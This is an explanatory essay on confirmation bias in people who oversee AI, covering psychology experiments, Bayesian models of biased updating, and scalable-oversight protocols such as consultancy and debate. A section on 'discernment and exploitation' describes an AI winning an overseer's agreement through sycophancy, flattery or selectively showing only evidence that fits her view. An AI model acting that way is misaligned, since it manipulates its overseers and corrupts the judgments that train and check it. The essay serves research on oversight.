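# Confirmation bias in people who oversee AI: explanations, arguments and dialogues

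## What is confirmation bias in someone who oversees an AI?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. It matters for artificial intelligence because people increasingly have to decide whether an AI system is right based on reasons the system itself gives. In a medical study of the bias, Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 75 psychiatrists the file of a 65-year-old man who had come to hospital after a suspected overdose of sleeping pills and who described himself as often sad and close to tears. All but two of the psychiatrists suspected severe depression, but the correct diagnosis was Alzheimer's disease. The psychiatrists could then ask for up to twelve more items of information. Six had headings that supported depression and six had headings that supported Alzheimer's, but the full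 texts pointed strongly to Alzheimer's. Ten psychiatrists asked for more items in favour of their first diagnosis than against it, and seven of those ten finished with the wrong diagnosis, compared with 27% of those who asked for more items against it. However, ten is a small group, and on average the psychiatrists asked for slightly more evidence against their first diagnosis than for it.

No AI took part in that experiment, but suppose that Mr L's doctor suspects depression and reads a report in which an AI system argues for Alzheimer's disease, citing the patient's memory problems. The doctor is now an overseer, a person who must decide whether an AI system's answer, advice or conduct is right. Other overseers approve or block the actions that an AI agent proposes, or look for errors in its output before anyone relies on it. Others supply the judgments on which developers train their models.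 In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that scored well. A rater's wrong verdicts therefore affect the model's answers to everyone, not just one patient. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, and in their experiments they usually call the overseer a judge.

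### Confirmation bias and its neighbours

In *Confirmation Bias*, the standard psychological account, Nickerson (1998) stresses that the bias is mostly unwitting. Unlike a defence lawyer, who knowingly builds a one-sided case, Mr L's doctor thinks she is examining the patient when she asks about his sleep and mood, never tests his memory, and puts his forgetfulness down to poor concentration. She is protecting her prior belief, meaning what she believes, and how strongly, before she reads the AI's argument. The strength of the belief matters as much as its content. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three experiments in which physicians who began with high certainty asked for less information, evaluated it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often.

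Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and attend too little to evidence against it. Here it would push the doctor the other way, leading her to drop depression and write down Alzheimer's because that was the system's output. She would happen to be right about Mr L, but she would be wrong about the next patient for whom the system erred. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contradictory information, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Experience gives only partial protection. In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a supposed AI suggestion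 was wrong.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or cue on a later judgment. Unlike confirmation bias, it doesn't require a belief about the patient. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) give the example of a neutral remark that someone is the 47th patient of the day. If the remark moved a doctor's estimate of Mr L's chance of dementia closer to 47%, the number would have anchored her, though she had no hypothesis to defend. In practice the two biases are hard to separate. When a patient suggests a diagnosis and the doctor sticks to it, the suggestion may have worked as an anchor or as a hypothesis that she went on to confirm, and an experimenter who never recorded her earlier opinion cannot tell which. Showing an AI's answer at the outset creates the same difficulty. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy.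 Martínez and Martínez argue that other reference points may be enough to counter an anchor, while confirmation bias often calls for a deliberate search for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

Belief bias is a narrower term for judging an argument by whether one accepts its conclusion. For example, someone might argue that severe depression makes people tearful, Mr L is tearful, and so Mr L has severe depression. The same argument could be made with Alzheimer's disease and forgetfulness. Both versions are flawed because other conditions cause the same symptom, but a doctor who suspects depression is likely to notice the flaw only in the argument for Alzheimer's. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes a similar bias, "explanation confirmation bias", which is the habit of rating an AI's explanation by how well it matches the explanation one expected. The researchers noticed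 this bias in themselves when they looked over maps of the words that had most influenced a model. They thought well of a map when it highlighted the words they would have picked.

Motivated reasoning starts from a wish. The doctor, for example, may have already told Mr L's wife that her husband is depressed and would hate to take it back. Nickerson treats this as the easier form of confirmation bias to understand, but he also documents the bias in people with nothing at stake. In a task Peter Wason devised in 1960, people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested the guess only with more even numbers, so they could not find out that the real rule was broader, for instance any three increasing numbers. They had no personal interest in what the rule was, so hiring overseers who do not care which answer wins will not remove the bias.

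### A view on the question and a view on the AI

Mr L's doctor has prior beliefs about both his diagnosis and the AI system's accuracy, and these can favour different conclusions. Suppose she puts depression at 80% and Alzheimer's at 20%, and believes that the system picks correctly between them 75% of the time, whichever is true. If it names Alzheimer's, the odds of Alzheimer's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%, so depression is still more likely. If she believed the system was right 90% of the time, the odds would rise to 9:4, or about 69%, and she should change her mind. Neither response is biased. She would be biased if a prior belief also changed how she read the evidence, so that she gave the memory test less weight than it deserved.

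If the system had argued for depression, both priors would have favored that diagnosis. With the 75% system, she would have been about 92% confident in the wrong diagnosis and would have had little reason to order the memory test.

An overseer's view of the AI can also be hostile. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, lists both over-reliance and algorithm aversion as hazards for overseers. An overseer with algorithm aversion doubts the machine too much and adds unnecessary checks. The survey also reports that people have repeatedly proved poor at judging how well they can assess a given machine.

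Confirmation bias can work in favour of either prior. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told the people in their main experiment that an AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The researchers' interpretation was that these people then seemed to confirm a belief that the AI was probably right. Automation bias and confirmation bias overlap here, since a person who starts by trusting the machine goes on to collect evidence for its answer. The overseer may not need to see the answer. Recchia and colleagues use the term "implicit consultancy" for cases where she already knows or guesses what the system would claim. For example, someone checking whether a powerful model is truthful about its own good intentions may lean towards yes simply because the model is so good at everything else.

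### What the overseer sees

In an explanation dialogue, the AI gives reasons for a claim, and the person can question them, object and add reasons of her own. The doctor reads that Mr L's memory problems suggest Alzheimer's, types that depressed patients forget things too, and the AI answers her objection. She chooses what to ask and when to stop. Some systems store the reasons as a graph of arguments that support and attack one another, while in others a language model just writes the next reply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses such dialogues by treating the person as a checker who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often, in each round, a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Confirmation bias could plausibly raise both rates, because the doctor may choose a weak check, such as whether Mr L is tearful,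 and may misread the result of a good one.

In consultancy, one AI argues to the overseer for a single assigned answer, which in many versions is right only half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a version that takes about eleven minutes. The judge reads a claim about COVID-19, marks it true or false and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4o then makes a fluent, referenced case for one side, which the researchers picked at random. It answers the judge's questions and presents its final evidence, and the judge marks the claim again with a written justification. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the AI argues dishonestly half the time.

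Open consultancy looks almost the same to the overseer as ordinary consultancy, except that the AI argues for the answer it selects. It is the closest of these set-ups to everyday use of a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues' participants set a slider to show which of two answers they favoured. They adjusted it after reading the answer of the language model GPT-4, and again after about twenty minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 75%, compared with 50% in ordinary consultancy. In *Confirmation bias*, the longer version of the same work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) trace a stricter sense of the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which the evaluator's verdict also serves as a training reward, so the AI learns to convince the evaluator.

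In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the overseer decides between them. Michael and colleagues gave judges a question about a story they had not read. In the main experiment, people, most of them from New York University's debate team, stood in for the AIs. The judge first states a probability for each answer, then sees both opening statements together. Word-for-word quotations from the story appear in yellow, and a side panel lists them in story order. After every round the judge revises the probabilities and either stops or asks for another round. The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge with 80% on the correct answer therefore gains from one more round only if that probability rises to about 83%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel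 and colleagues, 2024) added open debate, in which one AI picks its side and the other has to take the opposite one.

### Discernment and exploitation

An overseer's discernment is how much more often she ends up with the AI's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. It is a better measure of how good an overseer she is than how often she agrees with the AI, which is a poor measure. The overseers in this table are invented, and the third never reads the argument.

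| Overseer | Ends with the AI's answer when it is right | Ends with the AI's answer when it is wrong | Discernment | Correct verdicts if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct verdicts if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 55% | 86.5% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70% | 70% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% | 95% |

A is easier to persuade, and B is the better overseer, even though A gets more verdicts right in the last column and blind agreement beats both. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, blind agreement catches none of the errors, A catches 20% and B catches 70%. B's verdicts are also more informative than A's, however often the AI is right. B accepts right answers 2.3 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 1.1 times for A, and B's rejections distinguish wrong answers from right ones a little better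 than A's do. A developer who trained a model on A's approvals would reward a wrong answer nearly as often as a right one.

Real judges can resemble both A and B. Rahman and colleagues split their consultancy sessions by whether the AI argued for what the judge already thought. Discernment can be calculated from their table, though they do not report it. When the AI argued for the judge's view, judges ended with its answer in 90% of sessions where it was right and 81% where it was wrong, a discernment of about 9 points. When it argued against their view, the figures were 75% and 51%, or 24 points. The same pool of people was much worse at spotting a false case when it supported something they already believed.

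Asking overseers how much they trust an AI does not measure how well they tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

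An AI system that gains from agreement can exploit an overseer's low discernment. Exploitation means winning the overseer's agreement by methods that would work just as well if the claim were false. One way to do this is through sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they already think or want to hear. A system that argues for depression because it has noticed that the doctor suspects it would have done so whatever was wrong with Mr L. Flattering the doctor into accepting Alzheimer's, the correct diagnosis, would also be exploitation, because the flattery would work just as well if that diagnosis were wrong.

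None of this requires a false statement. The system could show the doctor the six items in Mr L's file that favour depression, all of them accurate, and leave out the six that favour Alzheimer's. She already suspects depression, so she has no particular reason to ask what is missing. Michael and colleagues met the same problem in their consultancies. The quotations were always genuine, but the consultant chose them, and one round could reveal on average no more than 1.8% of the story. With human consultants, 52% of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

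## How does a prior belief change the weight given to an argument?

Even an overseer who has all the relevant evidence can give it the wrong weight. The usual standard for the right weight is Bayes' rule, which Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise belief in the claim, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. Suppose Mr L's doctor is 80% sure that he is depressed and a colleague is 20% sure. If they differ only in this prior belief, they should multiply their odds by the same number after hearing the same argument, so they should still disagree.

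A simple way to model confirmation bias is to multiply the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, when the evidence contradicts the reader's existing belief. Evidence that supports the belief keeps its full weight. A reader with *w* = 1 is unbiased, and one with *w* = 0 ignores contrary evidence. With *w* = 0.5, the reader in effect uses the square root of the likelihood ratio for contrary evidence, so an argument that should divide her odds by 3 divides them by only about 1.73.

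Suppose the doctor reads one argument for depression with a ratio of 3 and one equally strong argument against it, with a ratio of 1/3. Her prior odds are 4:1.

- With *w* = 1: 4 × 3 × 1/3 = 4, so she stays at 80%.
- With *w* = 0.5: 4 × 3 × √(1/3) ≈ 6.9, so she rises to about 87%.

Each further pair of arguments multiplies the biased doctor's odds of depression by another 1.73, so after five pairs she is about 98% sure of that diagnosis. Her colleague has the same bias but doubts depression, so he halves the weight of the arguments for it. His confidence in that diagnosis falls from 20% to about 13% after one pair and to about 2% after five, even though both doctors have read the same ten arguments, which together favour neither diagnosis.

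Under this model, bias slows correction but doesn't prevent it. If the doctor read only arguments against depression, each with a ratio of 1/3, the doctor's belief in depression would fall below 50% after two arguments without bias, and after three with *w* = 0.5. The order of the arguments can also matter when the belief is weak. A biased reader who starts at 60% ends at about 72% if she reads the supporting argument first. If she reads the opposing argument first, she drops to 46%. She then discounts the supporting argument because it now contradicts her belief, and she ends back at 60%.

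### Looking for confirming cases

People who choose their own evidence may never see the evidence against their belief. In Wason's 2-4-6 task, only six of his 29 students found the right rule without first announcing a wrong one. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, nevertheless defended testing cases that fit one's guess. This strategy fails in Wason's task because people usually guess a rule that is narrower than the real one.

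In other situations the same habit is the quickest way to find out that one is wrong. Suppose that ten patients in a hundred have Alzheimer's disease, and that a doctor uses a rule of thumb to pick out ten patients, of whom six have it. Testing a patient she picked gives her a 40% chance of discovering a mistake, compared with 4 in 90, or about 4%, for a patient she didn't pick. Similarly, an overseer looking for an AI's rare errors will learn more per check about how good her suspicions are if she checks the answers she already suspects, but she can find errors she missed only by checking the others.

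Selective search does more damage when it determines which arguments a person reads. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) gave students a board of sixteen hidden arguments about gun control or affirmative action, each labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. Each student could open eight. The researchers asked the students to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to other students. The third of students who knew most about politics chose their own side's arguments about 70–75% of the time. In that group, opponents of stricter gun control opened on average six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

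A reader who chooses six arguments for a claim and two against it can be misled even if she weighs each one fairly. If each argument for the claim had a likelihood ratio of 3 and each argument against it had a ratio of 1/3, the eight together would multiply her odds on the claim by 81, unless she corrected for having chosen them herself.

### Judging and answering unwelcome arguments

In their 1979 experiment on capital punishment, Lord, Ross and Lepper chose the evidence for their participants. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one with evidence that the death penalty deters murder and one with evidence that it doesn't. For each study, the student first read a card with the result and reported any change of mind on a scale from −8 to 8. The student then read about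 the study's method and criticisms of it, rated the study, and again reported any change of mind. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe its design and results.

| | Supporters (24) | Opponents (24) |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted was the study showing deterrence? | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted was the study showing no deterrence? | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing was the study showing deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
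| How convincing was the study showing no deterrence? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in attitude after both studies (positive = more in favour of the death penalty) | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Lord, Ross and Lepper called the pattern in the ratings "biased assimilation". They called the growing gap in attitudes "polarization", meaning that people on opposite sides become more extreme after seeing the same evidence. The gap was much smaller at first, when the students had read only the card reporting deterrence. At that point, both groups said they favoured the death penalty more than before, supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4. After reading the details and criticisms, the opponents said the same study had moved them 0.9 points the other way. The extra material may have given them something to object to, and a long explanation from an AI could do the same for an overseer who disagrees with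 it. The replication supports this idea less, because its groups had already moved about three points in opposite directions after reading only the two result cards.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that any argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader judges it without much more work, but if it conflicts with them, she searches her memory for material against its premise or conclusion, and what she finds lowers her rating. If they are right, people should read unwelcome arguments more slowly and have more thoughts about them, mostly objections. A rival explanation is that people have stored more reasons for their own side. That would also make their thoughts one-sided, but they should have as many thoughts about welcome arguments as about unwelcome ones.

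In their first experiment, 54 students read fourteen short arguments, one for each side of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because it risks killing innocent people, and its partner was that the penalty should stay because an executed person cannot commit another crime. Students were asked to rate how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true. On five of the seven issues, they rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones and took longer to read them. When they later listed their thoughts about some of the conclusions, they raised more objections to the unwelcome ones. The other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood-alcohol checks, showed no reliable difference. The arguments on the two sides had almost the same average rating, 3.53 and 3.57 out of 7, so poor arguments on one side cannot explain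 the result.

Taber and Lodge found a similar pattern with longer arguments from real political groups. Students with strong views or good political knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their views, and nearly all the thoughts they wrote down about these arguments were criticisms. In most comparisons, the ratings of students who knew least or had weak views showed little or no bias. Taber and Lodge suggest that knowledge gives people more material for counterarguments. An expert overseer might therefore be harder to correct when she is wrong, although the study tested knowledge of general political facts, such as the majority Congress needs to override a veto, rather than professional skill.

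Someone can raise only sound objections to an unwelcome argument and still reach a biased judgment if they scrutinize welcome arguments less closely. The doctor may find real flaws in the case for Alzheimer's by examining it closely. Her mistake is examining the case for depression less closely, so she misses its flaws. The instruction to "consider the opposite" is meant to make people look for objections to welcome arguments too.

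### Weighing someone else's opinion

An overseer often gets an answer and a level of confidence before seeing any argument. Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others' Opinion Strength*, studied how people use such information when it comes from another person. Participants met a partner and then separately made 175 judgments about whether a property's asking price was higher or lower than a displayed figure, betting between 1 and 60 cents on each. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw each property again with what they believed were their partner's judgment and bet. They could then change their own bet but not their judgment. A computer generated the partner's responses, which agreed with the participant's judgments half the time.

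The 31 participants in the analysis raised their bets by an average of 7.94 cents when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.57 cents when the partner disagreed. They raised their bets further when an agreeing partner had bet more, but the size of a disagreeing partner's bet had no clear effect. Participants remembered disagreeing bets as well as agreeing ones, so Kappes and colleagues doubt that inattention was the cause. They suspect that people dismiss a contrary opinion as wrong, and that its strength then seems irrelevant. If overseers treated an AI this way, an overseer who was wrong would react to the AI's correction much the same whether its stated confidence was 60% or 95%.

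The fall was about 45% of the size of the rise, but this doesn't translate directly into *w* = 0.5, because both were measured in cents, not log odds. The experimenters had also fixed participants' judgments to make them feel committed. Kappes and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that found no confirmation bias when people could reverse their judgments and earned money for assessing them accurately, though the new evidence there was visual and not someone's opinion. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the bias is most evident when people are highly confident in their decisions. An overseer with a tentative view who can still change her verdict may therefore give contrary advice more weight than Kappes's participants did.

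Mercier and Sperber are more optimistic about how people treat other people's reasons. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved for use in argument. On their account, people are lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons for their own views, but they are more demanding when they assess someone else's reasons and can recognise good ones. One piece of evidence is Wason's selection task, a four-card logic puzzle that most people fail alone but groups solve much more often after discussion.

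Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People gave arguments for their answers to logic problems and later assessed what looked like another person's arguments for different answers. On one problem, the argument was really their own, and the answer labelled as theirs was someone else's. Among those who missed the switch, more than half rejected their own argument. They did so more often when their original answer had been wrong.

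This result fits Edwards and Smith's, since the participants thought the argument contradicted their own answer and examined it closely. But here the scrutiny helped them tell good arguments from bad ones. Readers can check the answer to a logic problem once someone shows them how, but nobody can settle the effect of the death penalty by reasoning alone. Mercier and Sperber's claim is therefore most encouraging for overseers who can check the steps of an AI's argument themselves.

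### When is it rational to discount an argument?

Jern and colleagues argue that polarization in the death-penalty experiment doesn't prove that the students were biased. They imagine Alice, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that expert consensus agrees with her. She assumes that if the consensus is right, each study has a 90% chance of reaching the true answer. If the consensus is wrong, she expects researchers' biases to make a study equally likely to come out either way.

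Alice then reads one study for deterrence and one against. The probability of that pair is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if the consensus is wrong and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% if it is right. The mixed result is therefore evidence that the consensus is wrong, and Alice believes that if it is wrong, it is probably because the death penalty works. By Bayes' rule, her belief that it works rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob's beliefs are the reverse of hers, so his belief that it works falls from 20% to about 12%.

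These figures, which follow from Jern and colleagues' assumptions, are almost the same as those for the biased doctor and her colleague after one pair of arguments. An experimenter who saw only the beliefs before and after could not tell Alice from a reader with *w* = 0.5. More evidence would separate them. After five mixed pairs, Alice would be at about 94% and further pairs would hardly move her, while the biased reader would be at 98% and still becoming more confident.

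Benoît and Dubra make a related argument in *Apparent Bias* (2019) that the meaning of evidence can depend on a second question, and that people who have already learned different things about that question can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Jern and colleagues argue only that the experiment cannot rule out that the students in 1979 reasoned like Alice.

One experiment used an invented patient to gain more control over what its 417 online participants assumed. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and said which class the patient's disease probably belonged to. They then received two test results that could not both be right. In one condition, Bayes' rule implied that the conflict should make them surer of their first answer, because one result named a very unlikely disease and was probably false. When a question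 drew attention to the conflict, 43% became surer in this condition, compared with 22% in a control condition where the conflict should have changed nothing. Without that question, the most common response was to become less sure. People followed the rule only in part, and none had a long-held opinion about the patient to defend.

A surprising claim can also be a reason to trust its source less. Suppose Mr L's doctor thinks an AI system is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a useless one, right 50% of the time, so she expects it to be right 70% of the time. The system's diagnosis is Alzheimer's, which she had thought 20% likely. The likelihood ratio is 70/30, so her odds of Alzheimer's should rise from 1:4 to 7:12, a probability of about 37%. Her probability that the system is a good one should also fall, from 50% to about 34%.

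The doctor can reasonably apply this lower trust to the system's opinion on the next patient. But if she also uses it to discount what the system has just told her about Mr L, she counts her surprise twice, although this would feel to her like sensible caution about an unreliable machine. She would then put Alzheimer's at only about 30%, as would a reader with *w* ≈ 0.66.

Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that people can reasonably rate a study more harshly when it contradicts what they have good reason to believe. They objected to people then using that harsh rating to strengthen the same belief. Jern and colleagues reply that Bayes' rule sometimes requires this, as it does for Alice. But Alice held her assumptions about experts and their studies before she read anything. If she had adopted them afterwards to explain away the study she disliked, Bayes' rule would not justify strengthening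 her belief.

### Does contrary evidence backfire?

If *w* were below zero, a reader would become surer of her belief after reading an argument against it. Political scientists call this the backfire effect. The best-known evidence for it is Nyhan and Reifler's 2010 study, in which conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction saying it did not. If the effect were common, correcting a mistaken overseer could make her surer of her mistake.

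Later work suggests that corrections rarely backfire. In an early round of experiments, Porter and Wood tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people and found backfire on only one, the claim about Iraq's weapons (Poynter, 2016). In the full set of experiments, which covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 participants, they found no correction that backfired (Wood and Porter, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2017). According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

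Guess and Coppock raise a related doubt about polarization. In the 1979 experiment every student read the same mixed evidence, so Lord, Ross and Lepper had no comparison group. They also asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people, they found the same biased ratings, and supporters and opponents again reported moving apart. These 118 were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Comparing these groups showed that supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had received.

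A low rating for an argument doesn't show that it had no effect. An opponent of the death penalty can call a study poor and still become a little less sure of his position. Guess and Coppock note that none of the replications that measured attitudes before and after had found polarization. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes real polarization as possible but infrequent, and distinguishes it from cases in which someone with no settled view forms one.

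Taber and Lodge did find polarization when they measured attitudes before and after students read arguments. Among the most politically knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes became on average 27% more extreme. Across both issues, the students whose ratings or choices of arguments were most one-sided became more extreme, while the most even-handed did not. Taber and Lodge suggest that earlier researchers missed the effect because their arguments were too dull and their measures too crude. But Taber and Lodge had no group that answered the attitude questions twice without reading anything in between, so Guess and Coppock's complaint about missing comparison groups applies to their study too.

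These findings are evidence against a negative *w*, but they don't show that *w* equals 1. A reader with *w* = 0.5 also shifts toward contrary evidence, but less than she should. She can accept a correction and still become more extreme after a balanced exchange, because she gives the argument for her own side its full weight. For someone overseeing an AI, backfire is probably a smaller worry than underweighting. A good argument against a false belief will usually help, but it may not help enough, particularly if it is presented with an equally persuasive argument for the false belief.

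### How to tell bias from a different prior

An overseer who rejects an AI's argument may be biased, may have started with good evidence against its conclusion, or may have good reason to distrust the system. One way to tell these apart is to ask what she expects to believe after hearing the argument. Under the standard rules of probability, her present belief should equal the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Dorst calls this the martingale property in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* and argues that real polarization often violates it, because people's beliefs drift in predictable directions.

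Suppose the doctor is 80% sure that the patient has depression and is about to consult an AI that she believes is right 75% of the time. By her estimates, the AI has a 65% chance of agreeing with her.

| What the AI names | Her probability of this | Belief in depression afterwards, *w* = 1 | Belief in depression afterwards, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 65% | 92% | 92% |
| Alzheimer's | 35% | 57% | 70% |
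| Weighted average | | 80% | 84% |

The biased doctor can expect to gain about four points of confidence just by consulting the machine, whatever is wrong with Mr L. Alice had no reason to expect a gain on average, even though a mixed pair of studies made her more confident. Two studies in favour of deterrence would have raised her confidence to about 96%, and two against would have lowered it to about 54%. The average across all possible outcomes, weighted by the probability she gave each one, is still the 80% she started with.

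*Rational Polarization* (Dorst) goes further, arguing that on the standard assumptions, predictable polarization is irrational whatever people's background beliefs or levels of trust, so background beliefs like Alice's cannot excuse it. Dorst rejects some of those assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational. The disagreement affects whether an overseer who predictably grows surer of an answer after doing research should be called biased, but if the answer is false, she will approve it whether or not her growing confidence is rational.

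Experimenters can design studies that avoid much of this dispute. They can record what each person believes about the question and how accurate she thinks the AI is. They can then randomize whether the AI argues for or against her view and whether it is right, and include a group that reads no argument. Jern and colleagues' analysis implies that if two people make the same assumptions about how the evidence arises, and differ only in how likely they thought the conclusion was beforehand, the evidence should multiply their odds by the same factor. A consistent gap between the weight people give to welcome and unwelcome arguments would then be a sign of bias.

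Acceptance rates alone are weaker evidence, because even an unbiased overseer will agree more often with an AI that shares her view, whether it is right or wrong. Results from Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions on COVID-19 claims can be used to allow for this. When the AI argued for the judge's view, the odds that the judge ended with its answer were about 2.1 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with about 2.9 times when it argued against the judge's view. If judges had only been more willing to accept arguments for their own view, and had told good arguments from bad equally well in both cases, the two ratios should have been roughly the same. The difference suggests that judges checked arguments for their own view less well, but it is calculated from rounded percentages and is small enough that chance could explain it.

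## How do people judge an AI's explanation when they already hold a view?

Researchers who study AI advice usually first ask people for their own answer. Participants then see the AI's recommendation, often with its reasons, and answer again. This shows what they believed beforehand, but not how accurate they expected the AI to be, unless the researchers also ask about that. Most of this research concerns medical decisions.

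In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students a written case to diagnose, then showed them a recommendation from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgment.

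Even an unbiased person would show both findings, because a surprising claim lowers trust in its source. Suppose a psychologist who is right 70% of the time has to choose between two diagnoses. She thinks the AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Her probability that the AI is good should rise from 50% to about 57% if it agrees with her, and fall to about 40% if it disagrees. For a colleague who is right 95% of the time, it should rise to about 63% or fall to about 22%. Greater scepticism among experts is therefore reasonable if they really are more accurate, but claiming expertise does not establish that they are.

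### Confidence after agreement and disagreement

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, studied 81 lay people, most of them under 35. Each participant read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave two or three sentences of reasons. The researchers had scripted a recommendation for every diagnosis, so the voice could agree with each participant four times and contradict them four times.

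| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Participant changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain how often people changed their diagnosis. They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on changes in confidence. They argue that someone equally sensitive to agreeing and contradicting advice would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they would gain after agreement.

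When people can switch to another diagnosis, an unbiased person can gain a lot of confidence if the AI agrees with her and lose none if it contradicts her. Suppose a participant gives her first choice a 60% chance and the other two diagnoses 20% each. She believes the AI is right 75% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong diagnosis. If it agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 90%. If it names one of the others, that diagnosis should now have a 60% chance and her original choice 30%, so she should switch and be as confident in the new diagnosis as she was in the old one.

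The participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it provide better evidence of bias. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, much less than it rose when the AI agreed. However, they may have kept their diagnosis because they were unusually sure of it or had a low opinion of the AI, and the analysis did not separate participants by how much they trusted the AI. The researchers also didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether people who changed their diagnosis made it more accurate.

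The experiment also compared a human-like voice with a machine-like one. Participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, but the type of voice had no detectable effect on their decisions, confidence or speed.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, when clinicians agreed with information from an AI, it most often matched an assessment or plan they already had. One clinician, who had decided against giving a patient fluids, said that learning most clinicians had done the same "gives me a little reassurance". Clinicians less often adopted the AI's plan without already having one of their own. In many other cases, they agreed with the information but denied that it had influenced them.

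### Advice close to one's own estimate

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests of the tumour need a certain minimum. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts saw the same images with an AI model's estimates, the cells it had detected, and its clearest examples of a tumour cell and a normal one. The model was real, and it was very accurate on about half the images and much less reliable on the rest. In each round, the experts had a ten-second timer for half the images.

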